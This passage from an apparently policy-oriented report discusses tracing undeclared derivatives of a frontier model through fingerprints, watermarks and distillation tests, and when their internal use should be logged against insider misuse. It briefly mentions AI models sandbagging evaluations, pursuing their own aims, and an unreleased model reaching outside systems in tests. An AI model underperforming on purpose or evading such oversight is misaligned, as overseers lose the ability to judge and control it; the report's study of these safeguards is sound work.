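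Other tests compare models' internal responses to the same inputs. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning, merging and distillation can all weaken this evidence. A developer could also plant a fingerprint in M before staff make any derivatives, though this would not help with derivatives that already exist. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted fingerprints still worked after quantization, and most still worked after later fine-tuning.

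### Distilled models

D3 contains none of M's weights, so comparing weights can't connect them. Even tests based on answers may point to the wrong model. Stemma's benchmark, for example, labels each distilled model as a derivative of the model it started from, not of its teacher. To recognise D3, an auditor needs some trace of M's outputs.

#### Watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. When several next words would do, the software uses a secret key to influence the choice. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can detect the pattern. A student model trained on enough of a teacher model's watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern. The null hypothesis is that the student's text is independent of the teacher's key, which is how *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) states it for a similar method.

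Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed the strongest such test so far, at Meta. The auditor has the teacher write text under the real key and 999 decoy keys, and then measures which key's text the student's writing most resembles. The measurement uses a small separate model and filters out whatever models trained without the watermark have in common. The p-value is

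p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

If the real key comes first, p is 0.001.

The researchers distilled 1,200 student models, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, from a teacher that wrote solutions to maths problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when each watermarked choice depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45% when it depended on the longest. The best earlier test detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the maths, so they are less worrying. Rounding the students' weights to 8 bits made almost no difference to detection.

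A negative result doesn't rule out that a model is a derivative, though. The auditor has to know what the student learned in order to test it on similar material. In another experiment with the shortest stretch of text, the test detected 96% of student models trained on maths from their answers to similar maths problems, but none from their programming or chat. The test also did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the watermark, and some kinds of later training weakened the signal considerably.

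Some developers already watermark their models' text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for its current models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, and warns that some older models may not carry them reliably under certain settings. A developer that wanted to use watermarks as evidence about models distilled by its own staff would have to watermark the text staff generate internally as well as the answers customers receive.

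#### Traces without a watermark

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked for signs of distillation in unmarked text. They compared a student with an earlier version of itself, on the theory that training on a teacher's outputs makes those outputs easier to predict. For each possible teacher the score is

score = (earlier version's error on the teacher's text) − (student's error on the same text)

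The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source. This worked almost perfectly when the researchers knew the real teacher was among the candidates. They identified the right teacher from four candidates for 19 students they had trained, and picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven public models.

Deciding whether any of the candidates had taught the student was harder. Accuracy was 82.9% when the researchers had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but 60.5% when the teacher was new to the test. Guessing would have scored 50%. With new teachers, when the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

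The method failed completely on the public models when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. An auditor inside M's developer could get M's reasoning, so this needn't be an obstacle. A bigger difficulty is that D3 learned from M's outputs from the start, so no version of D3 predates the distillation. The auditor would have to use another model for comparison, and Rawat and colleagues found that the method works best when that model is reasonably similar to the student.

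If no suitable earlier version exists, the auditor can train comparison models, some distilled from the teacher and some not. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some small models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. They detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, but tested only one teacher and one type of student.

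Results are weaker for models that handle images as well as text. A test in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked a real student above an unrelated model about 85% of the time, but it detected only 33% of the students at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ordinary fingerprints did little better than chance.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a developer has 1,000 internal models that its registry lists as unrelated to M, but 10 of them are undeclared derivatives of M. An auditor tests all 1,000 with a method that detects 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 2% of unrelated models.

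| | Undeclared derivatives | Unrelated models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8.5 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| Not flagged | 1.5 | 970.2 | 971.7 |
| All models | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The auditor should expect about 28 flags, of which only about 30% are correct. The test is fairly accurate, but unrelated models outnumber derivatives 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. Derivatives made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger set that Nikolić and colleagues used, which helps explain why such a high share of their flags was correct.

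The result would be worse for distilled models. With a 33% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the auditor would get about 13 flags, a quarter of them correct, and would miss about seven of the ten derivatives.

A second test of the flagged models helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, about 7.2 real derivatives and 0.4 unrelated models would be flagged twice, so 95% of the remaining flags would be right. Two tests that compare answers could easily make the same mistake about models trained on similar data, so a comparison of weights or training order would be a better second test after a test of answers.

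An auditor could start logging all 28 flagged models immediately, since a few weeks of unnecessary logs do little harm. It could then ask each model's maker for the training data and job records, compare them with the computing time used, and stop the extra logging for any model that clearly has an independent origin. Accusing a maker requires much stronger evidence, because most makers of the flagged models have done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that Stemma's scores should never be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

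The auditor could also inspect a random sample of the unflagged models, but a small sample would probably miss the one or two derivatives among the 972.

All of these tests require the suspect model, or at least text it wrote. If someone has a private copy of D2 that isn't among the 1,000 models, even a perfect test of those models won't find it. The auditor first has to search for models that the registry doesn't list, both as files in the company's storage and running on its chips. If the copy has left the company, the auditor can test it only after the copy or some of its output turns up.

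## When is a derivative capable enough to count?

After an auditor traces a model to M, someone must still decide whether it is capable enough for its use to be logged. The most important measures are how far it outperforms models that anyone can download and whether it could help cause severe harm, regardless of which models other people have. Training compute, size and the share of M's score that it keeps are easier to determine, but all three can mislead. Tests also tend to underestimate what models can do, which favours the inheritance rule proposed earlier over one that requires proof of ability.

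### Five yardsticks

Engineers can estimate a training job's compute before they start it, which is partly why lawmakers rely on it. But compute doesn't measure a model's ability. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from later training. A cut-off based on the initial training run would treat the two versions the same.

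Size is also an unreliable measure of capability. GLM-5.2 and its predecessor GLM-5.1 both have 744 billion weights, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability and GLM-5.1 scored 40, according to the firm's *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Part of the gain may come from working longer, since GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. A fixed size limit would also go out of date quickly. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

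The share of the parent's score that a derivative keeps measures its ability only relative to the parent. A derivative that keeps 60% of the score of a model that is exceptionally good at hacking may be more dangerous than one that keeps 99% of a mediocre model's score.

Absolute thresholds avoid this by describing what a model can do. OpenAI has two, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for capabilities that could open new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, adds three tiers of risk. In the top tier for cyberattacks, a model with tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

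These thresholds don't move when public models improve. OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools of 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best models of 2023. However, the thresholds are poorly suited to the danger of a power grab. OpenAI's framework describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory, sets no tiers for it, and has no category for political strategy.

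Anthropic's policy does address insiders, at one very high threshold, which is reached once models could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The case should account for unauthorised changes to models and for misuse by the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. These logs would probably show the making of D2, but might not include an executive's later conversations with it.

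An executive could gain a lot from a model well below that threshold. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with lighter measures may be sensible, and a duty to log derivatives would be a natural choice for one of those measures.

The last measure is how far a derivative outperforms public models. It most directly addresses the worry about exclusive access, because an insider gains little from a derivative's ability alone if everybody can use an equally good model. But a model that the public can match may still be dangerous. Epoch AI's list includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. A logging rule could therefore cover any derivative that either passes an absolute capability threshold or substantially outperforms public models.

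### How much of M's lead a derivative keeps

Suppose that, on a test of finding software flaws, M solves 80% of the tasks, a derivative 74% and the best public model 60%. There are two ways to express what the derivative has kept:

share of M's score = 74 / 80 = 92.5%

share of M's lead = (74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 14 / 20 = 70%

The first figure includes the 60 points that anyone could get from the public model, while the second is based only on the points M adds. A developer could truthfully say either that the derivative is almost as good as M or that it has lost nearly a third of M's advantage over the public model.

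The second figure is also much less certain. If the test has 500 tasks, the standard error of the derivative's score is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 500) ≈ 0.0196, or about 2 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 70% to 78%. Taking the other two scores as exact, the derivative may have kept between 51% and 89% of M's lead. If each model took a separate set of 500 tasks, the range would widen to about 46% to 94%. Giving all three models the same tasks and comparing them task by task would usually narrow it. The auditor would need about 1,850 tasks to estimate the retained share of the lead to within 10 percentage points, even if the other two scores were exact.

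The share of the lead is also a poor cut-off because it depends on M's score. If M scored 95%, the same derivative would keep only 40% of the lead, while still scoring 14 points above the public model. If M scored 62%, its lead would be only two points, so a one-point change in the derivative's score would change the share by 50 percentage points. An auditor should therefore use the 14-point gap to decide whether to log the derivative, and the 70% to describe how it compares with M.

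Even the 14 points need interpretation, because some tasks matter more than others. A modest difference in skill at one step of an attack can determine whether the remaining steps happen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

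Averages across subjects hide differences between skills. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability but one from February 2026 in cyber skills. An auditor should compare models skill by skill and give most weight to the dangerous skill in which the derivative has the largest lead.

### When developers evaluate a changed model again

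Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave it to judgement whether a derivative is capable enough to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold without suitable safeguards. Its examples include distilled models and small updates whose abilities have risen unexpectedly, but somebody has to test a derivative to notice such a rise.

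OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally, and internal models only in some cases where they might get around oversight. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests.

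An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had more mechanical triggers. Anthropic would reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that includes better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The six-month limit would have led Anthropic to reassess a model that changed slightly every day, though possibly late. Anthropic could deploy or store a model under its existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

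Anthropic's current policy relies on risk reports that describe the company's models at the time of publication. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic also accepts a single analysis for a broad category of models, so that developers needn't write a new one for each release.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a developer makes a minor update, outside evaluators might need only basic access, enough to question the model and read its answers. This would save work, but the developer may not know in advance whether an update is minor.

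A safety team can reasonably skip a full evaluation of D1 if D1 is no more capable than M, because the team has already planned for M's abilities. But if D1 is as capable as M, that is a reason to log its use, so a developer that reused its re-evaluation triggers as logging triggers would leave out the derivatives most like M.

### What one test can miss

A test score shows what a model did under particular conditions, and a skilled user may get better performance from the model. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, includes finding good prompts, supplying tools and sometimes fine-tuning. AISI didn't tune its methods to the open models it tested, and said its results probably underestimate those models slightly. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

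Time and access also limit elicitation. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and another evaluator had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators may have to test the finished product with its safeguards in place. An internal auditor of D2 can avoid both problems by testing a version that doesn't refuse requests, using the same tools as staff.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The Decoder's report on OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the risks the company did not yet understand well enough to set thresholds for. Charnock and colleagues note that reading a model's reasoning can help evaluators tell apparent underperformance from a real limit. However, a model might not write its reasons down. Staff could also have a motive to get a low score, since it would free their model from logging.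 So the evaluator should choose the tests, and logging should continue until the result is in.

Training after the test can make the result obsolete. An exemption for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built from the same base model and announced two months later.

Extra computation can raise a model's success rate without any training. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

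1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the user has to be able to recognise a success. Still, an auditor who allows only one attempt may greatly underestimate what a patient user could achieve.

Comparing a derivative with a public model given the same token budget may be more reliable than comparing it with a fixed score. AISI first allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short cyber tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used more tasks, each open model matched the same closed model as before.

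Most tests also run only one or a few copies of a model, while a developer can run many more. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level systems, if those systems used computation as efficiently as the brain. D3 has a tenth as many weights as M, so the same chips could produce roughly ten times as much text with it. A thousand copies of D3 working on different parts of a job might get more done than one copy of M, even if each copy were much less capable than M.

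Finally, small models can be very good at one task. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. In one of their methods, a second model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. With this method, a Llama model with only 8 billion weights was at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o. Such training and selection methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, though the more persuasive models also made less accurate claims.

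A general test of ability would have ranked that small Llama model far below GPT-4o. At 4 bits per weight, the Llama model takes up about 4 GB. Persuasion is also one of the skills Forethought thinks could help someone seize power, so exempting all small models would be a mistake. Auditors should at least test a derivative on the skill its makers trained it for, using any software they built around it.

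### Covering every derivative until a test shows it is weak

Because test results are uncertain, the burden of proof will settle many cases. Suppose the rule covers models that score at least 70% on the test of software flaws, ten points above the public model. If the developer has to prove that a derivative is weak, the top of its confidence interval must be below 70%, which on 500 tasks requires a score of about 66% or less. If an auditor has to prove that it is strong, the bottom of the interval must be above 70%, which requires a score of about 74% or more. A derivative that scores between 66% and 74% is therefore covered if the burden is on the developer and exempt if it is on the auditor.

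The best argument for putting the burden on the developer is that a good test may take weeks, and people may be using D2 in the meantime. If the duty began only after a test, the developer could delay it by testing slowly. The developer also has the model, the training records and the staff who know what the model is for, so it can produce evidence much more easily than an outside auditor.

OpenAI already uses this presumption for safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says it has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence. A logging rule could apply the same standard to derivatives with less disruption, because logging a model doesn't stop anyone from using it.

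The case against the presumption rests mostly on the number of derivatives it would cover. A large developer may make thousands, and most will be weak or short-lived. AISI ran its simulated network attack ten times per model, and each full run with one of Anthropic's Opus models cost about $85. At that price, ten runs on each of 1,000 derivatives would cost $850,000 and would test only one skill in one simulation. The developer would also record more of its staff's conversations, including some with models that could do little harm, and staff might respond by using less convenient outside tools.

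Presuming that untested models are covered also leads developers to test them, which they would have little reason to do if untested models were exempt. But developers would prefer a low score, so someone independent needs to design the test and judge the result.

Simple screening would be enough for many derivatives. A spam filter that can only label messages, for example, doesn't need to be tested in a simulated network attack. Anthropic's idea of a single analysis for a category of models would also work here. The independent reviewer could test a few derivatives with the same parent, training method and narrow purpose, then exempt the whole group. A derivative would lose its exemption if it were retrained or put to a different use.

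### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the chance that an untested derivative is capable enough to matter, L the expected loss from failing to log it if it is, and c the cost of logging it needlessly if it isn't. Logging is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (L + c).

Suppose that needless logging costs $10,000 a year and that failing to log a capable model adds $5 million in expected losses. Logging is then worthwhile if the model has more than a 0.2% chance of being capable. Both sums are invented, and nobody can estimate the expected loss well, because it combines a small chance of misuse with a harm that money may not measure. But if that loss is hundreds of times larger than the cost of needless logging, a developer doesn't need to be sure that a derivative is capable before logging it.

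Logging too much is also easier to correct than logging too little. A company that has logged too much can stop, delete the surplus and apologise to its staff, but one that has logged too little can't recover conversations it never recorded.

The calculation can go wrong if weak models distract reviewers from strong ones. Suppose reviewers can read 200 suspicious sessions a week, and the software flags 2,000, of which 1,800 come from weak derivatives. If the reviewers choose at random, they will read about 20 of the 200 sessions that involve capable models. They could have read all 200 if the weak models weren't covered, so c is much higher than the price of storage.

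The developer can avoid most of this by recording widely and reviewing selectively. Logs from an untested derivative could stay in storage until a test shows that it is capable or an investigator has a reason to look. Reviewers would spend their time on models with a known lead and on unusually heavy use of any model. Separating recording from review makes logging every derivative by default look clearly better than waiting for proof that it is capable, a choice that would otherwise be much closer.

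### Ending the duty when public models catch up

Even a capable derivative needn't stay under a logging duty forever. If the danger is that a few people have a capability nobody else has, the duty could end once the public has it too. The derivative should be compared with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A closed model sold to the public usually has safeguards, and its provider can monitor its use, so customers don't get what an insider gets from a copy without guardrails.

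*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

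A fixed end date would fit this pattern badly, because the gap grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly. The gap also measures how long ago closed models reached Kimi's level, not how long open-weight models will take to match today's best.

The gap is wider for cyber skills. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. Some scores came from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have changed since.

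AISI's results from mid-2026 suggest that the gap also depends on task length. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer of those and treats them as weaker evidence. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates the gap at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, even by accident, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

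People can disagree about whether open-weight models have caught up with closed ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that they had, which made restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model pointless. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model when it was released that month, and found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of several leading closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. An executive who wanted the logging to stop could choose whichever of these comparisons best supported doing so.

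The rule should therefore specify the tests in advance and end the duty only when an open-weight model matches the derivative on every dangerous skill the rule lists. Suppose M's developer finishes training on 1 January, uses M internally for two months and releases it on 1 March. If open-weight models match M's general ability three months after release and its cyber skills after seven, the duty would end on 1 June under a test of general ability and on 1 October under a test of cyber skills. The internal months matter because only staff can use M during that time. Raschka also points out that developers may reach a given score privately before any public release.

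Each derivative would need its own end date. Public models would probably match D3 before they match M, but they might take longer to match D2 at finding software flaws, because staff trained D2 specifically for that. The developer should keep existing logs for some time after the duty ends, since misuse may develop slowly.

### Scale and guardrails after public models catch up

Open-weight models have largely removed the advantage an insider would get from a version without guardrails. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Users can often train away any refusals an open-weight model does have, just as staff can with M. The insider's advantage is therefore an objection mainly to a rule that compares the derivative with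 closed public models, rather than to any end date.

The objection about scale is much stronger. Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but few people can afford to run thousands of copies, so equal ability per copy doesn't give outsiders equal power. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 100,000 such runs would cost $4.6 million. An executive could order the same amount of work on a developer's own chips without paying for it personally, and few people might notice if the usage weren't logged.

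Insiders may also be able to connect the model to the developer's systems. An agent that can read the training code or change the developer's next model is more dangerous than an equally capable agent on a stranger's computer. Adler also wanted logs partly to catch models that pursue their own aims, and that danger remains when other people get similar models.

For these reasons, the duty could shrink instead of ending. Once an open-weight model has caught up, the developer could stop keeping full transcripts of ordinary conversations with the derivative. It would still log every session in which the derivative can reach sensitive systems, as well as large jobs. It would add up each person's use so that nobody could avoid the limit by splitting a large job into smaller ones.
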